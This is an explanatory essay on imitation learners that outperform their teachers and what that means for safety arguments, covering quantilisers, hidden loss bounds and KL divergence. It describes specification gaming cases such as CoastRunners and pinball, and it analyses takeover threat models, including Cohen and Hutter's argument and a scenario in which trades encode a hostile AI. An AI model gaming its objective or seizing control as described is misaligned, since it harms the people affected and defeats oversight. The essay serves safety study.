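# When imitation learners outperform their teachers, and what this does to the argument that imitation is safe

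## Imitation learning and what counts as beating the teacher

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded demonstrations. The demonstrator may be a person, such as a driver, surgeon or chess player, or another program. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of robotic grasping, where it is simple to demonstrate a good grasp but hard to write a scoring rule that produces one. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the basic technique to the late 1980s and to early self-driving systems that mapped camera images directly to steering commands. Its best-known products today are large language models, which are first trained to predict text that people wrote.

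Some imitation learners outperform their teachers, even though one would expect a copy to be at most as good as its original. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat whether an imitator should outperform its expert as a common point of confusion, and answer that it is not generally meant to; its advantages are speed, cost and availability. But *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess model that was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and reached a rating near 1500. Such results matter for safety because one argument for imitation is that a faithful copy can do no more unforeseen harm, on average, than the people it copies. A copy that plays better than those people must behave differently from them somewhere, and whether the argument still holds depends on where and by how much.

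### Copying as prediction

The demonstrator, or teacher, is the person or system whose recorded behaviour the learner copies. The teacher and the learner each have a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. The teacher's policy does not have to be good, and Foster and colleagues allow it to be any policy.

The simplest way to copy a policy is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as supervised prediction. The engineer collects pairs of situation $x$ and action $a$, then adjusts the learner's policy $\pi$ until it gives high probability to the recorded actions. The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid x)$ over the data.

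Take a crossroads where the only choices are left and right, and suppose the records contain ten visits to it, eight ending in a right turn and two in a left. If the learner turns right with probability $p$, its loss at the crossroads is

$$L(p) = -0.8\,\ln p - 0.2\,\ln(1-p).$$

A learner that flips a coin ($p = 0.5$) has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.50 at $p = 0.8$, where the learner matches the teacher's own proportions. It rises to 0.93 at $p = 0.99$ and is infinite at $p = 1$, because the learner then gives zero probability to a turn the teacher sometimes took. The loss doesn't depend on where the turns lead, so a perfect copy still turns left one time in five even if the left turn leads to a dead end.

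Language models learn by the same procedure. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and appending the token produces the next situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. The teachers are all the people who wrote the training text. If eight in ten of them continue "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra and two with Sydney, the best-fitting model gives Sydney a probability of 20%.

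Developers usually train a language model further after this stage, and some of that training is still imitation. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes imitation from other training by what the model has to match. A model that learns from answers paid raters wrote for the purpose is imitating those raters. When the raters only score the model's answers, the model is trained to match what people approve of, which can differ a good deal from what they would have produced themselves.

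### A definition

Zhang and colleagues consider $k$ teachers with policies $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Situations come from some fixed distribution, and for each one a teacher picked uniformly at random supplies the action. The combined records then follow the pooled policy, the plain mixture of everyone's policies:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

A reward $r(x, y)$ scores action $y$ in situation $x$ on the stated objective, such as winning at chess. Write $R(f)$ for the expected reward of a policy $f$ over a set of test situations. The learner $\hat f$ exceeds its teachers, or in the paper's word achieves transcendence, when

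$$R(\hat f) > \max_{i} R(f_i).$$

The right-hand side uses the single teacher who does best over the whole test. A learner can therefore count as exceeding its teachers even if, on each question, at least one teacher does better, provided that no single teacher is good at all of them. The definition also covers only what $r$ measures, so any harm that $r$ leaves out does not affect whether a learner qualifies.

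### Four standards

Cunningham distinguishes four possible standards for "better than humans" on numerical questions. Here $a$ is the true answer, $\hat a_i$ is the answer of person $i$ out of $m$, and $E$ is the average over questions. Each standard sets a different maximum for the learner's mean squared error.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl estimate the heights of two towers, which are 50 and 80 metres tall. Ana answers 50 and 86, Ben answers 56 and 80, and Carl answers 41 and 71. The last column gives the resulting thresholds.

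| Standard | Whose error sets the threshold | Formula | Towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 39 |
| Medium | The averaged answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ | 1 |
| Strong | The best person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 18 |
| Super-strong | The best person on each question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ | 0 |

(Cunningham's printed formula for the super-strong standard takes the minimum before squaring, which would pick out the lowest signed error; his verbal description fits only the smallest squared one.)

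A learner that copies only Ana has an error of 18. It meets the strong standard by a tie but fails the medium one badly. A learner that reports the average of the three answers for each tower, 49 and 79, has an error of 1 and beats every individual. It still misses the super-strong standard, because Ana got the first tower exactly right and Ben got the second. A learner could reach zero error by repeating Ana's answer for the first tower and Ben's for the second.

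If Carl instead errs in the other direction, answering 59 and 89, his errors are as large as before, so three of the thresholds don't change. But the averaged answers become 55 and 85, with an error of 25, and the learner that reports them now meets the medium standard while doing worse than both Ana and Ben. This is why Cunningham remarks that one cannot rank the medium and strong standards against each other. But a learner that meets the super-strong standard also meets the strong one, and a learner that meets either the strong or the medium standard also meets the weak one.

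Zhang and colleagues use the strong standard but exclude ties. Cunningham thinks that reducing noise and pooling expertise are not enough to meet the super-strong standard, and that a learner would need to interpolate between people, start from better prior assumptions than theirs, or use knowledge they have but cannot articulate. This requirement seems too strict for numerical answers. If Ana's estimate for a third tower is three metres too high and Ben's is three metres too low, the average of the two is exactly right and so more accurate than either.

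The averaged answer also differs from the pooled policy, although both average over the same people. The pooled policy averages probabilities, so a learner that follows it gives the first tower as 50, 56 or 41, each a third of the time. It never gives the average, 49, because none of the three people wrote that number. Its expected squared error is 39, no better than the average person's.

### Why an exact copy cannot win

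That 39 is an instance of a general result. Zhang and colleagues show in their Proposition 1, with a one-line proof, that for any teachers and any test, at least one teacher does at least as well as the exact copy.

$$R(\hat f) = R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The first equality holds because cross-entropy is lowest when the learner reproduces the proportions in its data, as in the crossroads example, and those proportions are the pooled policy. The next step follows because expected reward is a sum of probabilities times scores, so averaging the teachers' probabilities also averages their expected rewards. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the copy matches the best teacher if all the teachers are equally good and does worse otherwise.

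Real clones trained on pooled data can also do worse than the average. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, cloned human operators who had steered a simulated robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, clones of two experienced operators succeeded in 57% of attempts, clones of two inexperienced operators in 52%, and clones of a half-and-half mixture in 47%. This doesn't test the proposition directly, because it compares the clones with each other rather than with the operators, and the mixture held only 50 demonstrations from each pair. Still, mixing styles seems to hurt performance in a way that the idealised proof leaves out. In a smaller comparison with 40 demonstrations and a 25-second limit, clones of one experienced operator did better than a clone of the two experienced operators together.

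Proposition 1 concerns single answers. It also holds for whole runs of actions, such as a complete game or a page of text, if each run has one author and the learner's situation includes everything that has happened so far. The probabilities of successive actions then multiply to give the pooled probability of the entire run, so the same proof works with "run" in place of "answer".

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) restates a classical result that a clone without memory visits each situation as often, on average, as the mixture of its teachers does, when later visits are discounted. A score that adds up over visits with the same discount therefore equals the teachers' average. But the clone can join the beginning of one teacher's route to the end of another's. In a five-state example, no teacher ever travels from state 2 to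 state 4, but the clone sometimes does, by changing routes at a state where two paths cross. If the stated objective is to make that journey, the clone sometimes succeeds at something its teachers never did.

### What the proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is simplified. Most of the known ways a learner can outperform its teacher come from relaxing one of the setting's assumptions.

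The proof assumes that the learner samples from the copied distribution unchanged. Lowering a model's temperature setting changes the distribution by making the most probable action more likely to be chosen. This can average out errors that different teachers make in different directions, which is how the chess model gained its extra rating points.

It also assumes that all the teachers answer every question equally often. The conclusion still holds if their shares are unequal but the same for every question, because a weighted average is also no larger than its largest member. It can fail if the shares vary from question to question. If only Ana had written about the first tower and only Ben about the second, an exact copy at ordinary temperature would have had no error. The copy in effect imitates whoever wrote most about each question, which works well whenever people write mostly about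 what they know.

Every test question must have some chance of appearing in training. If a question has none, the training loss doesn't determine the learner's answer, which depends instead on how the learner generalises. The learner may then combine facts that no single teacher knew together, or end up knowing more than the weak teachers it learned from. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its three categories, skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation, on relaxing requirements like this one.

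The copy is exact only with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any policy. An inexact copy can perform worse than the teacher, as the robot clones did, but a copying error could also in principle be an improvement.

Less obviously, the reward for an action has to be fixed in advance. Three teachers of rock-paper-scissors might each play only one move, the first rock, the second paper and the third scissors. An opponent who studies their habits beats each of them every time, but can only break even on average against an exact copy of their pooled policy, which chooses among the three moves at random. The copy outperforms its teachers because the reward for a move depends on how well the opponent can predict it.

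Finally, the proof compares an unmodified copy with its teachers under the same conditions, but engineers seldom use a copy that way. They can search through its proposals and keep the best, or train it further on reward, as *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does to surpass an imperfect expert. They can also run it faster than any person works, in many copies at once, or for longer than any demonstration lasted. A learner that becomes very good at predicting people who plan might also develop an internal planner, whose aims could differ from those of the people it predicts.

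## Hidden loss and the argument that imitation is safe

Hidden loss is harm that the stated objective leaves out and the designers did not foresee. A learner can outscore its teachers and still cause such harm, because a stated objective rarely covers everything that matters. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases in which a program did well on the measured goal and badly on something its designers had left out. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program that had learned to maximise its score drove in a small circle, hit the same boost again and again, and never finished the race. In another case, simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew large legs and then fell over.

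Demonstrations can make up for part of what the objective omits. People who play CoastRunners mostly try to finish the race, so a program that copies them will mostly try to finish too, even if nobody tells it that finishing matters. The argument that imitation is safe extends this to every kind of hidden harm. A faithful copy repeats its teachers' mistakes about as often as they make them and adds no new ones.

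### The robust reward problem

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the argument into mathematical form. An agent chooses an action $a$. The designers give it a stated reward $U(a)$, but the action also has a hidden effect $I(a)$, which is negative if harmful, so the action's true value is $U(a) + I(a)$. The agent has no access to $I$, but it has a distribution $D$ that gives the probability of each action under the demonstrators' behavior. With several demonstrators, $D$ is their pooled policy.

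One assumption connects the demonstrations to the hidden effect. The demonstrators' own expected hidden loss is at most some number $k$:

$$E_{a \sim D}[I(a)] \ge -k.$$

The agent has to choose a strategy $S$, again a probability for each action, that does as well as possible against the worst hidden effect the assumption permits:

$$\max_{S} \; \min_{I:\, E_D[I] \ge -k} \; E_{a \sim S}[U(a) + I(a)].$$

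Carey calls this the robust reward problem. It sets a very cautious standard because, in effect, an opponent sees the strategy first and then decides which actions are harmful, with $k$ as the main constraint.

An exact copy passes because, if $S = D$, its expected hidden loss equals the demonstrators', which is at most $k$ by assumption. We don't need to know what the hidden effects are for this to hold. But the copy is only as safe as the demonstrators. If the surgeons in the data leave an instrument inside one patient in 5,000, the copy will too.

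The assumption can also fail. Carey justifies it by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention a possible failure but should rarely commit it. A reader of *When to use quantilization* applied the idea to schoolteachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Someone pointed out in reply that nothing in this example keeps the gap between test scores and real teaching small, since every teacher might exploit the tests as far as possible. In that case $k$ is large, and a perfect copy of the teachers would exploit the tests just as much.

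### When hidden effects can only be harmful

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, studied the case where hidden effects are either harmful or nil, and proposed a compromise between copying people and maximising the stated reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market. A pure maximiser does not take into account whether its trades cause a crash. A quantiliser, as Taylor's compromise is called, chooses at random among the better actions that people might plausibly take.

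A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ ranks the demonstrators' actions by stated reward, keeps the highest-ranked actions that make up a tenth of what the demonstrators do, and picks among these in the same proportions as the demonstrators. Each action fully inside that tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was for the demonstrators, and actions outside it never occur. With $q = 1$ the quantiliser copies the demonstrators exactly. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the demonstrators sometimes take.

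Its safety depends on the likelihood ratio $S(a)/D(a)$, the learner's probability of an action divided by the demonstrators' probability of it. For a quantiliser this is never more than $1/q$. Write $L(a) = -I(a)$ for the hidden loss, which is never negative when effects are one-sided. Then

$$E_{S}[L] = \sum_a S(a)\,L(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,L(a) \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}.$$

The first inequality replaces each $S(a)$ with $D(a)/q$, which is at least as large. This cannot lower the sum, because no term is negative. (Carey's post mistakenly gives the limit as $kq$ in one place; the proof in his paper gives $k/q$.) The derivation uses only one property of quantilisers, the cap on the ratio, so the same limit holds for any learner that makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as its teachers do.

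Suppose the demonstrators choose equally often among 1,000 actions, one of which has a hidden loss of 1,000 while the others have none. They lose 1 on average, so $k = 1$. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ picks evenly among the 100 actions with the highest stated reward. If the bad action is among those 100, the quantiliser takes it 1% of the time and loses 10 on average; otherwise it loses nothing. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest stated reward, so it loses 1,000 if that action is the bad one.

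Now suppose the demonstrators take the bad action one time in a million, and it causes a loss of a million. The demonstrators still lose 1 on average and the quantiliser still loses at most 10, but the maximiser may lose a million. The maximiser's possible loss grows without limit as the bad action gets rarer and worse, even though $k$ stays the same.

A smaller $q$ increases the stated reward but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the rewards of the original 1,000 actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with $k = 1$ as before.

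| $q$ | Average stated reward | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 (maximiser) | 99.95 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best guarantee comes at a $q$ of about 0.14. Moving from that $q$ to the maximiser gains 7 points of reward and risks nearly 1,000 of hidden loss. The best $q$ rises with $k$, and if the demonstrators' own hidden loss could be 50 or more, no quantiliser would have a better guarantee than the exact copy. *When to use quantilization* states informally that, in general, quantilising beats copying when some fairly common actions do much better than the average one.

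### Why the largest ratio matters

Taylor also proved that no strategy improves on the quantiliser here. For any strategy, let $a^*$ be the action with the highest likelihood ratio, $t$. The imagined opponent can put all the harm on $a^*$ by setting $L(a^*) = k/D(a^*)$ and $L = 0$ everywhere else. The demonstrators then lose $k$ on average and the strategy loses $tk$. The strategy's worst case therefore depends on its largest ratio, however closely it resembles the demonstrators elsewhere. Among all strategies whose largest ratio is at most $t$, the one with the most stated reward gives the full ratio $t$ to the top-ranked actions and nothing to the others, which makes it a quantiliser.

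A strategy that sometimes takes an action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee. The harm the opponent assigns to such an action doesn't count towards $k$, so it can be arbitrarily large.

Carey notes that some familiar ways of combining imitation with optimisation have this problem. A program might pick the single action with the highest weighted sum of stated reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. The resemblance term steers the program away from bizarre actions, but the program still puts all its probability on one action. If the demonstrators take that action once in 10,000 decisions, the ratio of the program's probability to theirs is 10,000. Adding an imitation term to the objective therefore does not by itself make the program as safe as an imitator, although a rule that keeps choosing at random can have a much smaller ratio.

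The same arithmetic gives the lowest limit that a learner can have if it outperforms its teachers. Suppose the demonstrators together succeed in a fraction $p$ of attempts and the learner succeeds in a fraction $s$. The learner's total probability of the successful actions is $s/p$ times the demonstrators', so at least one of those actions must be at least $s/p$ times as likely under the learner as under the demonstrators. A learner that raises the success rate from 20% to 60% therefore can't have a limit lower than $3k$. It can achieve exactly $3k$ by making every successful action three times as likely and every unsuccessful one half as likely. When the teachers already succeed half the time, even a perfect learner need not exceed $2k$. The lowest possible limit is high only for tasks at which the demonstrators hardly ever succeed, such as one they manage once in a million attempts.

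So when effects are one-sided, a learner can outperform its teacher and still have a limit on its hidden loss. That limit is looser than the teachers' own, by a factor that depends on how the learner gets its advantage.

### When hidden effects can also be good

The situation changes if hidden effects can be beneficial or harmful, with no limit on either. Suppose that, of the 1,000 equally likely actions, action A has a hidden effect of $-M$, action B has one of $+M$, and the rest have none. The demonstrators take A and B equally often, so the effects cancel and their expected hidden loss is zero, however large $M$ is.

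A learner might take A 1.1 times in 1,000 and B 0.9 times, and match the demonstrators on everything else. No action is then more than 1.1 times as likely as it was for the demonstrators. If effects were one-sided, this would add at most a tenth to the hidden loss. But here the learner loses $0.0002M$ on average, which is 200 if $M$ is a million and 200,000 if $M$ is a billion. Since $k$ is still zero, no multiple of $k$ limits the loss.

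Carey proves that this happens to every strategy other than an exact copy. Because probabilities add up to one, any strategy that differs from $D$ must make some action more likely and another less likely. The opponent assigns harm to the first action and benefit to the second, in amounts that cancel under $D$. Scaling both up leaves them cancelling under $D$, but makes the strategy's loss grow without limit. Quantilisers with $q$ below 1 therefore lose their guarantee too.

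Some terms in the first inequality of the derivation may now be negative, so replacing $S(a)$ with a larger number is no longer guaranteed to raise the sum. The argument therefore fails at this step.

A limit survives if benefits have a ceiling. If no hidden effect is better than $+c$, Carey's version of Taylor's theorem puts the quantiliser's expected hidden loss at no more than

$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

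With $k = 1$, $q = 0.1$ and a ceiling of 5, that is $10 + 45 = 55$. The extra term is needed because the demonstrators' average loss may be small only because hidden benefits offset larger harms, and a learner may keep the harms while dropping the benefits. If instead the harms have a limit and the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either exact copying or maximising. With the rewards in the table above, an exact copy guarantees 49 and a maximiser guarantees 99.95 minus the largest possible harm, so maximising is safer if no action can do more than about 51 units of harm.

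The absence of a guarantee shows only that the learner does terribly under some hidden effect, which the opponent in the proof is free to pick. If the learner's departures from its teachers were unrelated to hidden effects, it would be as likely to lean towards B as towards A, and on average would lose nothing by it. The departures are dangerous when an action ranks high on the stated objective for the same reason that it does harm. For example, the biggest and most heavily leveraged trades can be both the most profitable and the most likely to start a crash.

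### Single actions and whole runs

An "action" in the robust reward problem can be one move or an entire run of moves. A learner can be close to its teachers on each move but very far from them over a whole run. If it is at most twice as likely as its teachers to make any given move, it can be up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to make a particular run of 20 moves.

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If a program plays two unrelated games and quantilises each with $q = 1/8$, some pairs of moves become 64 times as likely as under the demonstrators. If the program instead ranks pairs of moves and chooses from the top eighth, no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

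The relevant limit depends on where the harm arises. If the two games are unrelated and the total harm is the sum of the harm in each, the per-game limit is enough, and the program's expected loss is at most 8 times the demonstrators'. If the harm comes from the combination, the limit is 64 times. Taylor gives an extreme example of harm from a combination. Every minute a program buys or sells one share, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. If the program's trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, every individual trade was at most twice as likely as in the base distribution, but the whole sequence was $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as likely. A more realistic example is a fraud carried out through letters, each of which an honest clerk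 might have written.

Even when harm adds up step by step, closeness on each step may not be enough, because actions change which situations come next. A driver who is slightly more likely than others to take the mountain road will meet much more ice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a study of how programs exploit flawed objectives, proves that almost any penalty on how much the learner's choices in each situation differ from the base policy's fails, in general, to guarantee anything about true reward. The paper does obtain a guarantee by comparing how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. A claim that a learner "stays close to human behaviour" is therefore of little use unless it specifies whether the comparison covers only the choices made in each situation or also how often each situation is reached.

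### Which assumption fits real tasks

*When to use quantilization* takes the unlimited two-sided case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous AI, because actions can have enormous consequences in either direction, and a trivial one can set off a chain of events that nobody traces back to it. Taylor had raised the same difficulty, calling it butterfly effects. Many ordinary human actions might turn out very well and many others very badly, with a modest average only because the two cancel. A quantiliser could then keep most of the expected harm and lose the benefit that offset it.

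In narrow tasks, hidden effects can come closer to being only harmful. One of Carey's test problems is a version of the arcade game Video Pinball in which the stated reward is the game's score. Trapping the ball between two bumpers earns points indefinitely, and the hidden effect is a penalty for doing this. The hidden effect can't be positive because the experimenter defined it that way. Outside a game, the claim that a hidden effect can't be positive needs an argument.

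The post gives four conditions for using a quantiliser on a real task. It must be enough to outperform the human by a small factor. Everything important must appear in either the stated reward or the demonstrations. The quantiliser must not make large unseen benefits rarer. Finally, the stated reward must rise steeply enough among the better actions to be worth the extra risk. Carey leaves open whether any important task meets all four conditions.

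The condition about unseen benefits looks the hardest to check, because a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ stops doing nine tenths of what people do. For example, a program that learns from doctors' consultations, with short visits as its stated objective, would imitate only the shortest tenth. Real doctors conducted all of these visits, and nothing in them need be harmful. But the program would lose a benefit no one had listed, the small talk in longer visits during which patients mention symptoms that turn out to matter.

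Redefining cost can make any task one-sided. Taylor suggests measuring an action's cost as its shortfall compared with doing nothing, and counting it as zero if the action does better than doing nothing. Costs are then never negative, and the $k/q$ limit always applies. But $k$ now has to cover all the hidden harm the demonstrators do, with no credit for the hidden good. In the example of actions A and B, $k$ is $M/1000$ instead of zero, so the limit again grows with $M$.

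The choice between the two assumptions therefore depends largely on how much hidden harm ordinary human behaviour does, before subtracting its hidden benefits. If the harm is small, a modest departure from that behaviour is tolerable even when some hidden effects are good. If the harm is vast but offset by hidden benefits, the theorem for two-sided effects applies in full. Even then, remote consequences that the learner can't foresee probably aren't systematically related to its choices and should still cancel out. Taylor's worry seems most serious for a system that can predict which ordinary actions will turn out very badly, or whose objective happens to favour them.

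### Faster minds but not better ones

In the post, Carey takes some consolation that exact imitation remains safe in theory on the two-sided model. The post mentions brain emulation, the proposal to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, and factored cognition, which splits a hard problem into pieces small enough for people or imitations of people to solve separately. The drawback, in Carey's view, is that such systems can basically provide only speed superintelligence, which is human-quality thinking done much faster, rather than higher-quality thinking.

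This fits the result of Zhang and colleagues that an exact copy scores only the average of its teachers. Together with Carey's theorem, it implies that no learner can both score above its teachers' average and have a proven limit on hidden loss when the reward is fixed, the learner and teachers face the same conditions, and two-sided effects are unlimited. To score above the average, the learner must differ from its teachers' pooled policy, and any difference removes the guarantee.

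*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitation does not limit a system to human ability. Developers train models on almost everything people have written, so a model could plan using a wider range of knowledge than any one person has. It can also use software tools, write new ones and, like the Go program AlphaGo, run specialised search algorithms on a scale no person could match.

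The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the post is about exact copies and the paper is about systems that developers build. Real systems could plausibly gain an advantage by combining different people's knowledge and by searching with tools, and the proof for exact copies covers neither. Even speed is not easy to separate from quality, since most people give better answers when they have longer to think.

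### No human has ever taken over the world

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*), argue for the safety of imitation without using hidden rewards or likelihood ratios. They consider only one outcome, in which an advanced imitation learner gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few people who did would accept extinction. A learner that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell from one. Since an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, it will probably not do this.

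Cohen and Hutter argue that training pushes the learner towards being indistinguishable from a human, which they regard as a fundamentally safe target, so anyone who concludes that it will end in catastrophe must be rigorous at every step. They rebut six arguments for that conclusion, most of which involve a goal-directed subroutine inside the learner. They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, without holding up imitation learners, which they consider safer.

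The argument requires less than the robust reward problem does in one respect. Hidden effects can be one-sided, and the learner can depart from human behaviour in many small ways, provided that none of this leads to the learner seizing control. The argument also covers less, because a learner that never seizes control could still do a great deal of hidden harm of more ordinary kinds, and Cohen and Hutter make no claim about that.

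To see how close the imitation has to be, suppose a judge sees a complete run, which is equally likely to come from the learner or a person, and has to say which produced it. One possible rule is to answer "machine" if the run includes a takeover of the world and to toss a coin otherwise. If no rule, including this one, is right more than 50.5% of the time, the learner's probability of a takeover can exceed a person's by at most one percentage point. An imitation that good is superb by everyday standards, but a 1% chance of extinction is far too high. The argument that imitation is safe therefore needs either a far closer match than any ordinary test could confirm, or some reason why the remaining errors wouldn't be catastrophic.

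Cohen and Hutter rely on the second, since a takeover is a glaring error and training corrects glaring errors first. But training can only correct errors that show up in the data, and the data contain no example of a person who could have taken over the world and declined. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove a firmer result for a learner that can ask its demonstrator for help while it works. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the learner also has an upper limit.

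### Ability and will

The main objection to the argument also rests on the lack of such situations. In a discussion of Cohen and Hutter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Matthew accepted their thesis but found the reasoning weak. He wrote that no human has taken total control of humanity because no human has been able to. This leaves no evidence about what people would do if they suddenly could, and he thought that some would certainly choose to rule everyone else.

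Another participant replied that few people even pursue that much power, because wealth has diminishing returns. Someone with 10 million dollars has little reason to take great risks for 10 trillion, and a good imitation would share this attitude. Matthew agreed about the risks, but he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted 10 trillion dollars without the broad consent of others, assuming they could get it and spend it.

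He seems to be right that history mostly reflects people's lack of ability. That weakens the first of Cohen and Hutter's two observations much more than the second. Plenty of people have wanted to rule, but hardly any have wanted everyone dead, so the argument that imitators won't cause extinction is stronger than the argument that they won't impose tyranny. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction. But copying human motives would still be a poor safeguard against a seizure of power if the imitator had abilities that the people it copied lacked.

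Matthew thinks imitation is safe because he doubts it will produce systems with godlike powers. He also warns against relying on a system's weakness in the long run. Relying on weakness is more doubtful when a learner outperforms its teachers, though how much more depends on what it has become better at.

### A better player is not a perfect imitation

A learner that outperforms its teachers can be distinguished from them by its skill, so it can't be defended on the ground that nobody can tell them apart. The chess model of Zhang and colleagues plays about 500 rating points above its strongest teachers, who were rated 1000. By the standard rating formula, it should score about 95% against them. A judge could have an unidentified player play ten games against 1000-rated opponents and declare it a machine if it won at least nine. Ignoring draws, this test would catch the model about nine times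 in ten and misidentify a 1000-rated person as a machine about once in a hundred.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion requires the learner to resemble people only in not doing anything catastrophic. A chess model whose results easily distinguish it from its teachers may be no more likely than they are to harm anyone. At a low temperature, it mostly plays the moves its teachers favour, with fewer of their blunders.

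Other skills bear more directly on the risk that a learner takes control. According to Matthew, no person has ever taken control because no one has had the ability. A learner that outdoes everyone at persuading people or breaking into computers has gained some of that ability, even if its motives are still exactly like its teachers'. Human history would then be a poor guide to whether it could succeed, and the safety argument would have to depend on whether it would try to take control.

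## What an imperfect copy guarantees

The guarantee for exact copying does not cover trained models, because their probabilities never exactly match their teachers'. Even a learner that performs no better than its teachers may therefore do things they never would. Carey's theorem already rules out a guarantee when hidden effects can be either helpful or harmful, with no limit on their size. When hidden effects can only be harmful, any remaining guarantee depends on which copying errors remain after training.

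### Which errors training penalises

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Behavioural cloning minimises the version that starts from the teacher:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, S) = \sum_a D(a)\,\ln\frac{D(a)}{S(a)}.$$

The cross-entropy loss is this divergence plus a constant that measures how unpredictable the teacher is. In the crossroads example, the constant is 0.50 and the coin-flipping learner's loss is 0.69, so its divergence is 0.19.

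Each term is weighted by $D(a)$, the teacher's probability of the action. The penalty is therefore large when the learner gives too little probability to something the teacher often does. An action the teacher never takes has a weight of zero, so assigning it probability is penalized only indirectly, because less probability is left for the actions the teacher does take.

The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, D)$, weights each term by the learner's probability and is infinite if the learner ever does something the teacher never does. This direction is more useful for safety but hard to train on, because computing it requires the teacher's probability of every action the learner might take, and demonstrations include only the actions the teacher took.

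Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use coins to show how much the direction of the divergence matters. The teacher is a coin that always lands tails, and the copy lands heads with probability $\varepsilon/2$. The divergence of teacher from copy is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon/2)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, while the reverse divergence is infinite for every $\varepsilon$ above zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the copy lands heads once in 200 tosses on average, and the first divergence is about 0.005. If heads is a catastrophe, the teacher's expected hidden loss is zero and the copy's is positive, so no multiple of the teacher's loss can bound the copy's. The example also shows a risk in reward training that keeps a system close to a copy, because the system's divergence from the copy can be small while its divergence from the teacher is infinite.

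A learner can be right to leave some probability on heads. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, puts the chance of heads at 1 in 1,000 after 998 tails in a row, because that many tosses can't rule out a coin that occasionally lands heads. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every candidate explanation of the teacher's behaviour by its probability. In a new situation, it has to allow for many actions the teacher would never take, because it doesn't know enough to exclude them. Language models usually compute token probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero.

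### Losses with and without a cap

A small divergence does guarantee something. It implies a small total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that teacher and learner give to any set of actions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(S, D) = \max_{A}\,|S(A) - D(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |S(a) - D(a)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,S)}.$$

For the two coins it is 0.005.

Suppose the loss from any action lies between 0 and a cap $B$. Going from the teacher to the learner moves a total probability of $\mathrm{TV}$ from some actions to others, and at worst all of it moves from harmless actions to actions that lose $B$. Therefore

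$$E_S[L] - E_D[L] \le B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(S, D).$$

If losses are capped at 1,000 and the total variation distance between the copy and its teacher is 0.01, the copy loses at most 10 more than its teacher on average. Rohatgi and colleagues use a similar inequality for quality scores between 0 and 1, with the related Hellinger distance in place of total variation.

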